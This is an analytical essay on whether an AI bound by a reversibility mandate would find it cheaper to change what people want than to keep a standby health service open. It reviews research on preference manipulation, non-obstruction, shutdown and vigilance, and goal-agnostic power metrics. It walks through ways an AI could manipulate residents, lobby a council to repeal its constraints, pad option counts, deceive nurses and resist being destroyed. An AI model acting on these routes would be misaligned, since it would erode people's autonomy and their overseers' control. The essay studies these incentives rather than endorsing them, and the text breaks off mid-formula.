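# Whether it is cheaper for an AI to change what people want than to keep their choices reversible

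## What is the claim, and why would anyone believe it?

A reversibility mandate is an instruction to an AI system to keep people able to undo or leave present arrangements. An AI under such a mandate may reorganise a city's transport or a country's courts, but people must still be able to return to the earlier system. One worry is that the AI could meet the mandate with less effort by changing what people want than by keeping a return possible, because letting people return takes very little effort if nobody wants to.

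The reversibility mandate appeals most to people who are unsure what a powerful AI should aim at, partly because it keeps mistakes correctable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees very little chance of writing down human objectives completely and correctly for machines that act in the real world. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. The mandate preserves the ability to undo in advance. It also leaves room for values to improve. Russell (2019) observes in *Human Compatible*, his book on how to control advanced AI, that no sensible person today would want to live by the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive.

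Economists call the value of keeping something available, beyond the value of using it, its option value. The idea goes back to Weisbrod (1964), who argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that society may do well to subsidise some services that private firms cannot run at a profit. In *Option Demand Revisited*, Krashinsky (1987) criticised part of the analysis but kept the concept, which applies to services that people need rarely and unpredictably and that nobody can restore once they close.

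Suppose an AI runs the health service for a region of one million people, and runs it well. Its mandate requires it to keep a human-run service on standby, with doctors and nurses who stay in practice and hospitals that could take patients, so that residents can go back to it.

The standby service is an option, meaning an alternative that people could still switch to. The demand for an option is how many people want it kept available, and how strongly. People can want an option they don't use, so a resident who has not seen a human doctor in ten years may still want there to be one. Demand can also change suddenly. Someone who has no interest in the matter on Monday may have a strong interest after a car crash on Tuesday. *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, an economics article, gives a similar example, in which a person would have to know whether he was going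 to have an accident to estimate his need for an emergency room. Low demand today is therefore a poor guide to what people will need later.

Preference shaping is any action by the AI that changes what people want, by argument or by other means. Most people would judge some forms much more harshly than others. Suppose the AI shows a patient accurate figures on how often it and human doctors miss a tumour, and the patient decides that the standby hospital is not worth having. This is persuasion, which changes a person's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. If the AI makes up the figures, or waits to raise the subject until the patient is frightened, that is manipulation, which works by deception or by bypassing the person's reasoning. Both lower demand for the standby service. The worry therefore applies even if the AI doesn't lie, although lying probably gives it more ways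 to change what people want.

Some fall in demand would happen anyway. Russell separates preference update, in which a person learns more about what she already wanted, from preference change, which in the extreme case comes from drugs or brain surgery. A patient who tries the AI clinic and finds that it suits her has updated, and nobody has wronged her. He also thinks any useful machine will affect preferences, because machines alter people's experiences and experiences alter what people want. The claim must therefore be the narrower one that the mandate gives the AI a reason to push demand lower than it would otherwise have gone.

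### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Keeping an option open costs something. The standby hospital needs staff and buildings whether or not patients come. What matters is the size of the bill, and how much of it disappears when demand falls.
2. Once nobody wants the option, the AI has satisfied the mandate, or the people in charge relax it. Whether this holds depends on how the mandate measures reversibility, and so on its wording.
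3. An AI can change what people want. The tests of this are how far an AI can move someone who is already talking to it, how much of that effect survives outside experiments, and whether demand can fall without anyone being persuaded of anything.
4. Changing what people want costs less than keeping the option open. To check this one needs a common formula for the two costs, a count of how many people would have to change, and a price for the risk of getting caught.
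5. Therefore an AI that looks for the cheapest way to meet its instructions will change what people want. This follows only if all four premises hold in the same case and over the same period.

The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious, or even to want power. The AI in step 5 acts like a contractor who saves money by doing only what a badly drafted contract requires.

Step 2 contains two possible premises. On one reading, the mandate counts an option only to the extent that people want it, so the saving is automatic once they stop wanting it. On the other, the written mandate is firm, but people administer it. A regional council might look at the empty wards and the annual bill, hear no complaint from voters, and vote sincerely, within the rules, to close the standby service. Careful drafting is less able to block this second route, because a council that can never repeal the mandate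 has given up some reversibility of its own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, gives as one reason for clear rules that the absence of firm commitments can create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". A mandate that lapses when people stop wanting the option seems to create such an incentive.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known source is Russell's book, and his first example is social media. The systems that choose what to show a user are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell argues that such a system can get more clicks by making the user more predictable than by only learning what the user likes, and he suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. He also blames these systems for the resurgence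 of fascism, among other things, which goes far beyond what the mechanism can support. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the more defensible claim that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization.

Later in the book, Russell generalises the argument, saying that an intelligent machine would have a reason to modify human preferences, "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from his warning and compares the problem to the observer effect, because a system that learns people's preferences often disturbs them as it does so. Russell treats the problem as an old one, and his 2022 essay compares it to the way culture and propaganda fit people's preferences to the existing power structure. That comparison both supports and weakens the claim,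 since rulers have always had an incentive to change what their subjects want but have not always succeeded.

Russell's design for safe AI has the machine start out uncertain about what people want. He reports that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still act to expand the set of actions open to that person. This should reassure anyone who likes reversibility, but the result depends on the machine's uncertainty. A machine that has narrowed what people want has less to be uncertain about, and so less reason to keep their options open. Russell suggests that machines learn which processes of preference change people accept, such as travel or open debate, and respect those. This helps, but views about acceptable processes are also preferences, and an AI could presumably shape them too.

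Stuart Armstrong's post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes the incentive more precisely. Armstrong supposes that an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences gets credit for achieving any goal people agree to. The AI then does best by getting people to agree to whichever goal is easiest to score highly on. He calls the resulting people "engineered fanatics".

He also saw that this problem could be detected by checking whether people's final values depend on an arbitrary choice of units. With invented numbers, an AI that can score 10 on goal *u* or 6 on goal *v* steers people towards *u*. If the designers then double the scale of *v*, the AI compares 10 with 12 and steers people towards *v* instead. If the AI could not influence anyone, the rescaling would be harmless, because whatever maximises *v* also maximises twice *v*.

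The test fails to detect what Armstrong calls yes-men, people an AI has changed so that they agree to anything it suggests. They are useful to the AI under many different scoring rules, so rescaling reveals nothing. For the health service, yes-men are more troubling than fanatics. An inspector might notice a million residents devoted to AI medicine, but is less likely to notice yes-men, because they have no particular view about hospitals. They would still agree if the AI proposed closing the standby service.

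*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the worry. An "intent-aligned" AI tries to do what its users intend, which many researchers treat as the goal of AI safety. The paper argues that this is not enough, because an AI can also alter what its users intend. It predicts that optimisation will drift towards doing so, because reducing people's agency is, in its words, "simpler than solving increasingly complex human problems". This is essentially step 4, and the paper asserts it more than it measures it.

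The evidence offered for the claim is a set of small simulations. In the main one, a simulated person chooses among four actions 10,000 times, and all four yield the same reward in the long run. When only random drift changes how much the person values each action, the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. When an AI also recommends the action it estimates to be best and nudges up the person's valuation of it, one action comes to dominate, even though each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random drift. Freezing the AI's picture of the person at the start slows the loss of options but doesn't prevent it.

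The figure of 1/200 is less alarming than it sounds. Random steps mostly cancel, so after 10,000 steps a simple random walk has typically wandered only about 100 steps from where it began. Over the same period, nudges of 1/200 of a step, all in the same direction, add up to 50 steps. Each nudge is small, but their total is comparable to the drift by the end, and they tend to favor whichever action the drift has already put ahead. The simulation does show that a weak but consistent influence can outweigh a strong random one. But the simulated person cannot resist, hears from nobody else and never notices the influence, and the AI gives up nothing by influencing them. The simulation assumes step 3 and works out a consequence, so it cannot be evidence for step 3. The AI also doesn't shape preferences to save money, since the lost options are a side effect of its advice.

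Mitelut and colleagues also propose a solution close to a reversibility mandate. They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. They would have the AI add up the values of all the goals open to a person and apply a penalty whenever the value of any one goal falls, so that gains elsewhere cannot simply offset the loss. In the simulation, a hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of an option preserved the range of choice, a result they call trivial. The claim about reversibility mandates therefore applies their argument against intent alignment to something very like their own proposal. Whether the argument succeeds there depends on whether the value the AI assigns to a goal falls when people stop wanting it.

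One of the authors posted an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* under the same title, and a reader there raised what is probably the best short objection. People value having good options to choose between, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to protect those options without a separate rule. The author replied that human values are flexible, and that an optimiser trading many goals against each other will erode this one unless it is kept out of the trade-offs. The reader seems right that a general wish for a way back is an extra obstacle. To end support for the standby hospital, the AI would have to change what residents think about having a choice as well as what they think about hospitals. But the author is right that this obstacle, like any other, takes resources to overcome, and an AI may have enough of them.

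### Four objections

The main objections all concern what the AI would have to spend or risk to change people's minds. People may resist persuasion, especially on something as personal as who treats their children, and those who do change their minds may later change them back. A campaign to persuade a million residents might also be discovered, and an AI that loses the region's trust stands to lose far more than the cost of a few hospitals.

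People also want the same thing for different reasons. One resident wants the human service because she distrusts machines, another because his sister is a nurse, and a third on religious grounds. An argument that persuades one of them may not persuade the others, and the few who still want the service might be enough to keep the option available. Finally, a persuader can only influence people who receive its messages, and healthy people rarely talk to the health service.

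If these objections are strong enough, step 4 fails and the AI is better off paying for the hospital. But they don't affect step 2. If the mandate doesn't let the AI save money when demand falls, it has no reason to shape anyone's preferences for the sake of savings, even if it could do so for free.

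## Does the wording of the mandate decide whether shaping wants pays?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin first defined freedom in a way that would favor changing what people want, and later corrected himself. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* he called political liberty "the area within which a man can do what he wants". By that definition a person gains liberty when someone removes an obstacle, but also when he stops wanting whatever lies behind it. Berlin acknowledged the problem in his 1969 introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, writing that if freedom depended on satisfying desires, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". He redefined liberty as the area in which nobody obstructs a person's actions, whatever that person wants. *Isaiah Berlin on Negative Freedom*, a Mises Daily essay that attacks Berlin on most other points, quotes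 both passages and the new definition.

A reversibility mandate can contain the same mistake, depending on small differences in wording. Suppose 200,000 of the region's million residents want the standby hospital. If the AI must minimise the number of residents who want a service they can't get, it can close the hospital and still score perfectly by first talking those 200,000 people out of wanting it. If the AI must maximise the number of residents who can get the service they want, it no longer helps to talk people out of wanting a service, but it does help to persuade them to want the AI clinic instead. Both clauses use a demand-weighted measure of reversibility, which counts an option only to the extent that people currently want it.

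The drafters could also order the AI to keep open every service that residents wanted when the mandate began. The AI would then save no money by changing what residents want later. But the mandate would not protect anything that people came to want afterwards, and it would make the AI maintain services that people no longer wanted. A mandate written this way in second-century Rome, for example, would still require the AI to maintain gladiator schools.

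The philosopher William Parent objected that Berlin's repair confuses freedom with opportunity, since someone too busy to buy a concert ticket lacks the opportunity but is still free to buy one. This may be a fair criticism of a theory of liberty, but opportunity is what matters for a reversibility mandate, because a legal right to see a human doctor is worth very little in a region that has none.

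In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster described what he called adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. The title refers to the fable of the fox who fails to reach some grapes and then decides they are sour. An AI that shapes preferences to save money has to work in the opposite order, because it can't close the hospital until demand has fallen.

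The order matters because Elster offered a partial safeguard against sour grapes. If a person is free to do something and equally free not to do it, she can't want to do it merely because she has no choice. Residents whom the AI persuades while the hospital is still open pass this test, so keeping an option open protects people from sour grapes but not from persuasion.

### How economists score a menu

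Economists have tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they give the person choosing, but they disagree about whether that person's wants should affect the ranking. Ryan's lecture slides *Freedom* (2012) mention counting the options as one possible rule, and indirect utility as extra information that a rule might use. Indirect utility is the value to a person of the best option in the set. It would fail as a measure of reversibility, because the AI could delete everything except each person's favourite without changing the score.

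Pattanaik and Xu (1990) took the opposite approach in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* and left wants out. They proposed three axioms. All menus with a single option rank equally, since none of them offers a choice. A menu of two options ranks above a menu with only one of those two. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other. It follows that a menu with only the AI clinic ties with a menu with only the human hospital, and that the two still tie after someone adds midwives to both. More generally, menus of the same size always tie, and a larger menu always ranks above a smaller one. The resulting rule is to count the options, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves called it naive.

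If the mandate requires the AI to preserve the number of options people have, the AI gains nothing by changing what people want, but it can pad the count with near-duplicates. For example, it could close the human hospital, open a second AI clinic with the same software and only cosmetic differences, and report no loss of choice.

The Stanford economist David Kreps had already given a different answer in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Kreps considered someone who picks a menu now and chooses from it later, without knowing what her tastes will be. To value the menu, she finds the best option on it for each taste she might have, then adds up the values of those options. By this measure, repainting the clinic gains the AI almost nothing, since hardly anyone will come to care about the paint. The hospital does count, because residents who ignore it today may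 come to want it. Kreps's measure seems closest to the reason for having a reversibility mandate.

But Kreps's measure depends on a list of the tastes a person might come to have, which an AI could shorten. If it makes residents so devoted to AI medicine that no other future taste is plausible, the hospital loses its value on Kreps's measure as well. The incentive resembles the one Russell described for social media, where a system gains by making users more predictable. Using possible future wants instead of present ones doesn't remove the incentive, but it makes the AI's task harder because the AI must change what people could come to want.

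### Conditions written for AI

AI safety researchers have met the same problem while trying to define an AI that people can correct. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the idea behind it as a simple test of whether the AI would still obey people who changed their minds. Turner's version takes a set of goals that people might have and compares, for each goal, how well people pursuing it would do with the AI switched on and with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive if switching it on does not make people worse off for any goal in the set.

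This condition doesn't depend on what people currently want. If residents could have had a human hospital without the AI, then an AI that closes it obstructs the goal of seeing a human doctor, even if nobody currently has that goal.

Carey and Everitt use a chatbot example to show that giving people what they want differs from leaving them in control. The user is equally likely to value the conversation or to dislike it. The chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the wrong thing and then does the opposite, so the conversation stops exactly when it should. The user gets the right result but has no control over it. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, she would be better off with the chatbot switched off.

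Turner also suggests a test for manipulation. If someone asks an AI for help buying shoes, and would have ended up with the blue pair whatever shoes she wanted at first, the AI has probably manipulated her. An inspector can't rerun one person's life with different starting wants, but could check whether residents who at first wanted different kinds of medical care all ended up at the AI clinic. This would also detect the yes-men that Armstrong's rescaling test misses, since they agree to the AI's suggestion whatever they wanted at first.

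The test can go wrong when the AI is honest. If residents learn from accurate figures that one service kills its patients, they will all avoid it, however different their tastes, even though the AI has manipulated nobody. The test therefore works better for what people ultimately care about than for their views on how to get it.

Non-obstruction can also forbid good advice. Suppose a region doesn't know whether it will mainly need emergency beds or long-term care. Its current plan is perfect for emergencies but only 40% as good as possible for long-term care. The AI knows a plan that would be 99% as good for emergencies and far better for long-term care. Read strictly, the condition stops the AI from mentioning this plan, because people who turn out to need emergency beds would lose 1%. Turner replies that non-obstruction is a way to understand why people want correctable AI, not a rule for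 an AI to follow. That answers the objection to Turner, but a mandate is a rule, so its drafters would have to allow small losses. They would also have to choose a baseline by deciding what "without the AI" means once the AI has been running for years.

### A score that ignores wants

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give the most developed goal-agnostic measure, meaning one that counts how many possible goals people could reach, whatever they want now. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) revised the measure and derived most of it from axioms. Heitzig and Potham want an AI to aim at human power, which they define as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The AI neither knows nor guesses anyone's actual goals, which they regard as changeable and impossible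 to identify reliably. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that goals might change at any time, because they want it to stay open to correction.

In this scheme a goal is simply a set of states of the world that a person might like to bring about. For each possible goal the AI estimates *C*, which is roughly the probability that the person would attain the goal if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power *I* is then

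*I* = log₂ (*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + … + *C*ₙ^ζ)

where *n* is the number of possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with different prizes for heads and tails on each, might end up with any of four prizes, but can make any one of them no more than 50% likely. Her power is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If a person can attain any of *k* goals for certain, the formula reduces to log₂ *k*.

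When everything is certain, this score is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule on a logarithmic scale. One of the axioms, neutrality, makes the score depend only on how attainable the goals are, regardless of which goals they are, so what people want cannot affect it.

Now suppose the region starts with eight kinds of medical care, each available to every resident with certainty, and the AI closes six of them. Each resident's goal-agnostic score falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Let the demand-weighted score be the share of residents who can get the kind of care they want. If everybody wants one of the two kinds that remain, this score stays at 100%. If a tenth of residents want one of the other six, it falls to 90%, and the AI can bring it back to 100% by changing what those residents want. That doesn't affect the goal-agnostic score, which stays at 1 bit until the AI reopens one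 of the six.

This is the main reason to think that wording matters. With a goal-agnostic measure and no way to amend it, step 2 of the argument fails, because a fall in demand saves the AI nothing. But the measure doesn't penalise preference shaping. If the AI talks a resident out of ever wanting a human doctor, the resident still scores 3 bits while all eight services are open. An AI might therefore shape wants for another reason, such as an objective that rewards influence over time, but it would have to keep paying for the hospital.

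A small 2025 simulation by Heitzig and Potham suggests that an AI can be useful to people even if it ignores what they want. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square she was trying to reach, and the robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation didn't test preference shaping, because the person had a fixed goal and no opinions for the robot to change.

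The formula also has to combine individual scores across the population, which could leave a minority worse off. One parameter controls how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. In the 2025 version it is set to 1, so no gain to one other person with at least two options can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but large enough gains to two other people can. An inequality that Heitzig and Potham derive in 2026 implies that the parameter would have to be about 20 to protect one resident's last choice against any possible gains to the other 999,999, if each of them starts with two options. If a council adopted the measure with its 2025 setting, the AI might therefore take away a few people's last alternative to benefit everyone else, without changing anyone's mind.

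### Ways around the goal-agnostic score

Somebody has to write the list of possible goals. After closing six services, the AI could describe each of the two that remain in four versions, say by day of the week and by language, and recover its 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can be misspecified or manipulated, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others. They propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the AI's model of the world divides those states, and Heitzig and Potham name that decision as another possible source of error.

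What people want can also affect the measure through its data. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from language models, which have learned what kinds of goals people have from large amounts of text. If nobody in the region has mentioned human doctors for thirty years, a model trained on what they wrote may leave human doctors off the list. The nominally goal-agnostic measure would then follow demand with a delay.

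They also mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the likelier goals. In the example of the eight services, closing six still lowers the score by 2 bits while the AI considers all eight goals equally likely. Once it is sure that residents want only the two it plans to keep, closing the other six doesn't lower the score at all. The score is the same whether the AI discovered those wants or produced them. The compromise would probably make the AI more helpful day to day, but it would bring back the incentive to shape wants that the original measure removes.

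The model of human behaviour creates a different problem. To estimate whether a resident could attain a goal, the AI needs to predict how she would act if she had that goal, which depends partly on what the AI has done in the past. Someone who has let the AI arrange her care for twenty years may no longer know how to find a doctor by herself. If the AI still assumes she is alert and practised at choosing, it will credit her with an option she couldn't use. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could produce "wishful thinking", and they identify the model of human behaviour as a particular danger.

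An accurate model has the opposite defect. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would avoid giving people too many options, because people who choose imperfectly make more mistakes when they have more options. Their formula gives the following scores for two invented residents, one of whom chooses more reliably.

| Resident | Eight options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | gets what she is after 51% of the time; 1.08 bits | 88% of the time; 0.63 bits |
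| Dulled | 28% of the time; −0.68 bits | 73% of the time; 0.10 bits |

Closing six services lowers the score for the alert resident but raises it for the dulled one, so the AI can close them and report that it has empowered her. An AI that maximised the score over the long run would have no reason to dull anyone, since the score is highest for the alert resident with eight options. But if long reliance on the AI dulls people anyway, or if an inspector checks only whether each decision lowers the score, the closures still go ahead. The AI has then reduced the resident's ability to act on her wants without changing what she wants.

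The measure also leaves room for deception. Heitzig and Potham say their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, in situations where true beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. A standby hospital could be such a case if it can survive only while nurses believe that enough colleagues will stay. The AI might then exaggerate how many intend to. That lie would keep an option open, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts.

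They also find that the AI would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently reduce the power of anyone who relies on its help. This is a serious flaw for a reversibility mandate, since the AI's own role may be the arrangement people most want to reverse. As a partial remedy, they propose making the AI assume that it might break down at any time, which would discourage it from letting people depend on it too heavily.

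### Persuading whoever can amend the mandate

Suppose the drafters solve all of these problems, but a council of 41 members keeps the power to amend the mandate. The AI now gains nothing by changing what residents want, but it can save the whole cost of the six unwanted services by persuading 21 councillors to drop the requirement. This is probably the most serious weakness of the goal-agnostic answer, because it applies however well the measure works.

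It wouldn't help for the drafters to treat the council's own power as an option and require the AI to keep the council able to either retain or repeal the mandate. A council that the AI has won over can still do either until it votes for repeal.

They might also require the council to vote twice. Heitzig and Potham's AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, especially one that it can't reverse. In their example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask for one confirmation. If mistakes are independent, that reduces the chance of a mistaken order going through from 10% to 1%. A prompt second vote would give less protection against persuasion, because a councillor whom the AI has convinced on Monday will normally confirm her vote on Tuesday. A second vote after several years would be a better safeguard, if the persuasion has worn off by then.

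Carey and Everitt set requirements for the overseer as well as the AI. They study a person who can order an AI to shut down, which is similar enough to a council that can enforce or repeal a mandate. The AI must obey the order. It must also ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever the information she has implies that letting the AI continue would be worse for her. And it must be cautious, meaning that people can always shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral level. Without caution, the AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the health service, caution nearly requires the standby hospital, because a region with no other doctors can't safely switch off the AI that treats its patients.

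They then connect this to Turner's condition by proving that an AI obeys and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. But Carey and Everitt note that people whose preferences have changed may pay less attention to the AI, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. An AI that wanted to be rid of the hospital would therefore try to make councillors so pleased with the AI clinics that they stop reading the reports on everything else.

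Carey and Everitt concede that an AI that met all three requirements could still influence people's moods and preferences. They imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer would let it continue because the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm. In the same way, an AI that ran excellent clinics might persuade a vigilant council to give up the midwives.

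Vigilance is also hard to specify. Its definition refers to what is truly good for the overseer, so an AI could enforce it exactly only if it already knew what that was. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI could simply do what is good for people, and would need instructions much less. They suggest methods that might get close enough, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, and tools that detect lying by inspecting an AI's internal workings. These methods should make it harder for the AI to mislead the council, but they would do less to stop it from persuading councillors with carefully chosen facts.

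Another approach, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, changes how the AI plans. The AI judges each plan by how it would turn out if the council kept the mandate and if the council repealed it. It treats either decision as imposed from outside, so it ignores its own influence on the vote. Lobbying the councillors then takes effort without improving the plan's result by this measure. The AI also has to keep the hospital ready in case the mandate stays.

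Causal indifference gives the AI no reason to keep the council well informed, and Carey and Everitt describe a case in which it fails to keep people in control. The AI might also change councillors' minds by accident, by running good clinics. But it would have no reason to spend money on changing them, a result the goal-agnostic measure can't achieve alone. A real council would probably write a weaker mandate, which leaves the AI some saving when demand falls. The size of that saving relative to the cost of persuasion then matters.

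## How can the two costs be compared?

An AI picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, so a cost affects its choice only by lowering the score. The obvious costs are money, such as nurses' wages for the standby service, and computing power, such as processing time for hundreds of thousands of conversations. If the objective takes no account of the budget, the expense of keeping the hospital doesn't lower the score, and the AI has no financial reason to get rid of it.

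Three other costs are easier to overlook. The first is lost performance, because the AI could have spent the same steps doing its job. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this the opportunity cost of influence. A clinic AI that spends the morning discussing the standby hospital sees fewer patients. The second is delay, since the AI has to persuade people now and the savings come later. The third is the risk to the AI's own position, because a region that catches it manipulating residents may replace it. Adding these up in dollars requires an exchange rate between them. The AI's objective implies one, though its designers may never have thought about it.

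### Why influence can pay in the long run

Carroll, Russell and colleagues make the formal case that an AI benefits from influencing what people want. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. At each step, the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a numerical reward and leads to a new state. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward within its horizon of *H* steps.

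In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both θ and the world, and the same action can earn a different reward when θ is different.

The AI then needs a rule about whose rating counts. One rule, called real-time reward, uses the person's rating at each step as she is at that step:

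*U* = *R*(*a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*a*₁; θ₁) + … + *R*(*a*ₕ₋₁; θₕ₋₁), with *h* = *H*

Here *a*ₜ is the AI's action at step *t* and θₜ is her state of mind when she rates it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow this rule, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. A demand-weighted mandate that measures demand again every year also roughly follows it.

In the main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same material at +100 and being left alone at −100. Showing him the material scores −100 the first time, because he still has his original preferences, and +100 each time after that. After two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20. After three steps, the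 totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. For any horizon of at least three steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected strongly at the start.

This depends on the converted Bob giving much higher ratings. If he rated the AI's work at 10 a step, the same rating the original Bob gave to being left alone, the AI would never recover its initial loss. In the health service example, the money the AI saves by closing the hospital corresponds to those higher ratings.

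It also matters which Bob does the rating. An AI that always used Bob's initial ratings would leave him alone. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, it would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. A mandate that protects only what residents wanted on its first day has a similar defect. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose ratings count and find that every rule either rewards some influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing.

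The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but welcomes the nudges once she has started exercising. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not Bob. This kind of arithmetic can predict when an AI will influence someone, but it can't show whether the influence is good for them.

### The theorem and its assumption

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it departs from that baseline. This definition is broad because it also covers changes the AI causes as a side effect.

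Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It covers a simple world with finitely many states and no chance events, in which a person has an original state of mind, A, and could move to a changed one, B. The condition is

*r̄*(π, *s*′, B) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, A) > ε

where *r̄* is the average reward per step over an endless run and ε is some positive margin. The first term is the average that some policy π earns after the person has changed, starting from the state *s*′ in which the change leaves the world. The second is the best average available from the initial state *s*₀ to any policy π₀ that never changes her. If the condition holds, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her.

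The proof works because the cost of changing someone is fixed, while the benefit keeps accumulating. As the run gets longer, the cost per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the AI could persuade 100,000 residents at $1,000 each, and this saved $40 million a year. It would spend $100 million and break even after two and a half years. At $10,000 each, breaking even would take 25 years. The theorem proves that a long enough horizon exists but doesn't specify its length.

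The theorem also assumes that nothing can return the person to state A once she is in state B. This is a strong assumption, and even Bob doesn't satisfy it, since he goes back to his original views as soon as the AI does nothing. Influencing him is still worthwhile for the AI because it receives another 100 in reward each time it shows him conspiracy theories. Keeping residents persuaded, by contrast, would presumably cost money. The argument from averages still works if the AI subtracts that cost from its average reward, but the condition is then much harder to meet.

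An economic model in *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) also links influence to patience. In it, a political elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to move public opinion. The elite is more willing to pay when it gives more weight to the future and when it gains more from getting its way. If it is unsure what it will want next, it also has a reason to keep opinion close to an even split, where a small shift can create a majority for either side. This model, too, leaves out forgetting, so opinion stays where the elite put it until somebody pays to move it again.

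### When a longer horizon discourages influence

Making the AI short-sighted does not always remove the incentive, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example about clickbait. A misleading headline earns a recommender system more reward immediately, but it also disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead and keeps replanning sticks to real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

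If the system can identify its last step in advance, its best plan is to show real news until then and clickbait at the end, when losing trust can no longer affect later steps. A health AI in the last year of its contract might have a similar incentive.

Some influence is worthwhile only over a medium horizon. In another of their examples, an AI that commits to influencing someone loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then receives a reward that starts at 9 and falls by one each step. Doing nothing gives 1 point a step. Influence has the higher total if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. With a shorter horizon, the AI doesn't make up its early losses, and with a longer one, the falling rewards eventually cancel the gain.

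No horizon is therefore safe for every kind of influence. A longer one may stop the system from producing clickbait but also let it discover slower strategies, such as making users addicted. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too heavily on users' immediate reactions in training, and so miss slow harms such as the loss of professional skills. They want training to take account of people's well-being over much longer periods. They seem right about the harms, but an AI with a longer horizon can also benefit from changing people even if the benefit takes longer to arrive. The proposal is safe only if the AI can't raise its long-term score by changing the people who supply it.

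An AI's horizon may also be longer than its designers think. Carroll and colleagues consider a video service that chooses one video at a time, based on its predictions of how long the whole session will last. If the service keeps retraining its predictions on the results of its choices, under ideal conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the entire session. By the same logic, a health AI that makes one decision at a time, but judges each by its predicted effect on ten years of spending, may behave as if it had a ten-year horizon.

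### A yearly comparison

The health service allows a rough comparison in dollars, using a formula and figures invented for illustration. Suppose the standby service costs *K* = $40 million a year, or $40 per resident. Of the million residents, 60% want it, and the mandate lets it lapse while support is below half. The AI must then change the minds of about 100,000 people to save any money, since changing 90,000 would leave support at 51%.

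Keeping the option costs *K* a year. Shaping preferences costs

12 × *d* × *n* × *c* + *q* × *F*

a year. Here *n* is the number of people who must change their minds, *c* is the price per changed mind, and *d* is the share of them who revert each month. The last two terms cover the risk to the AI's position: *q* is the chance in any year that somebody catches it, and *F* is the penalty in dollars.

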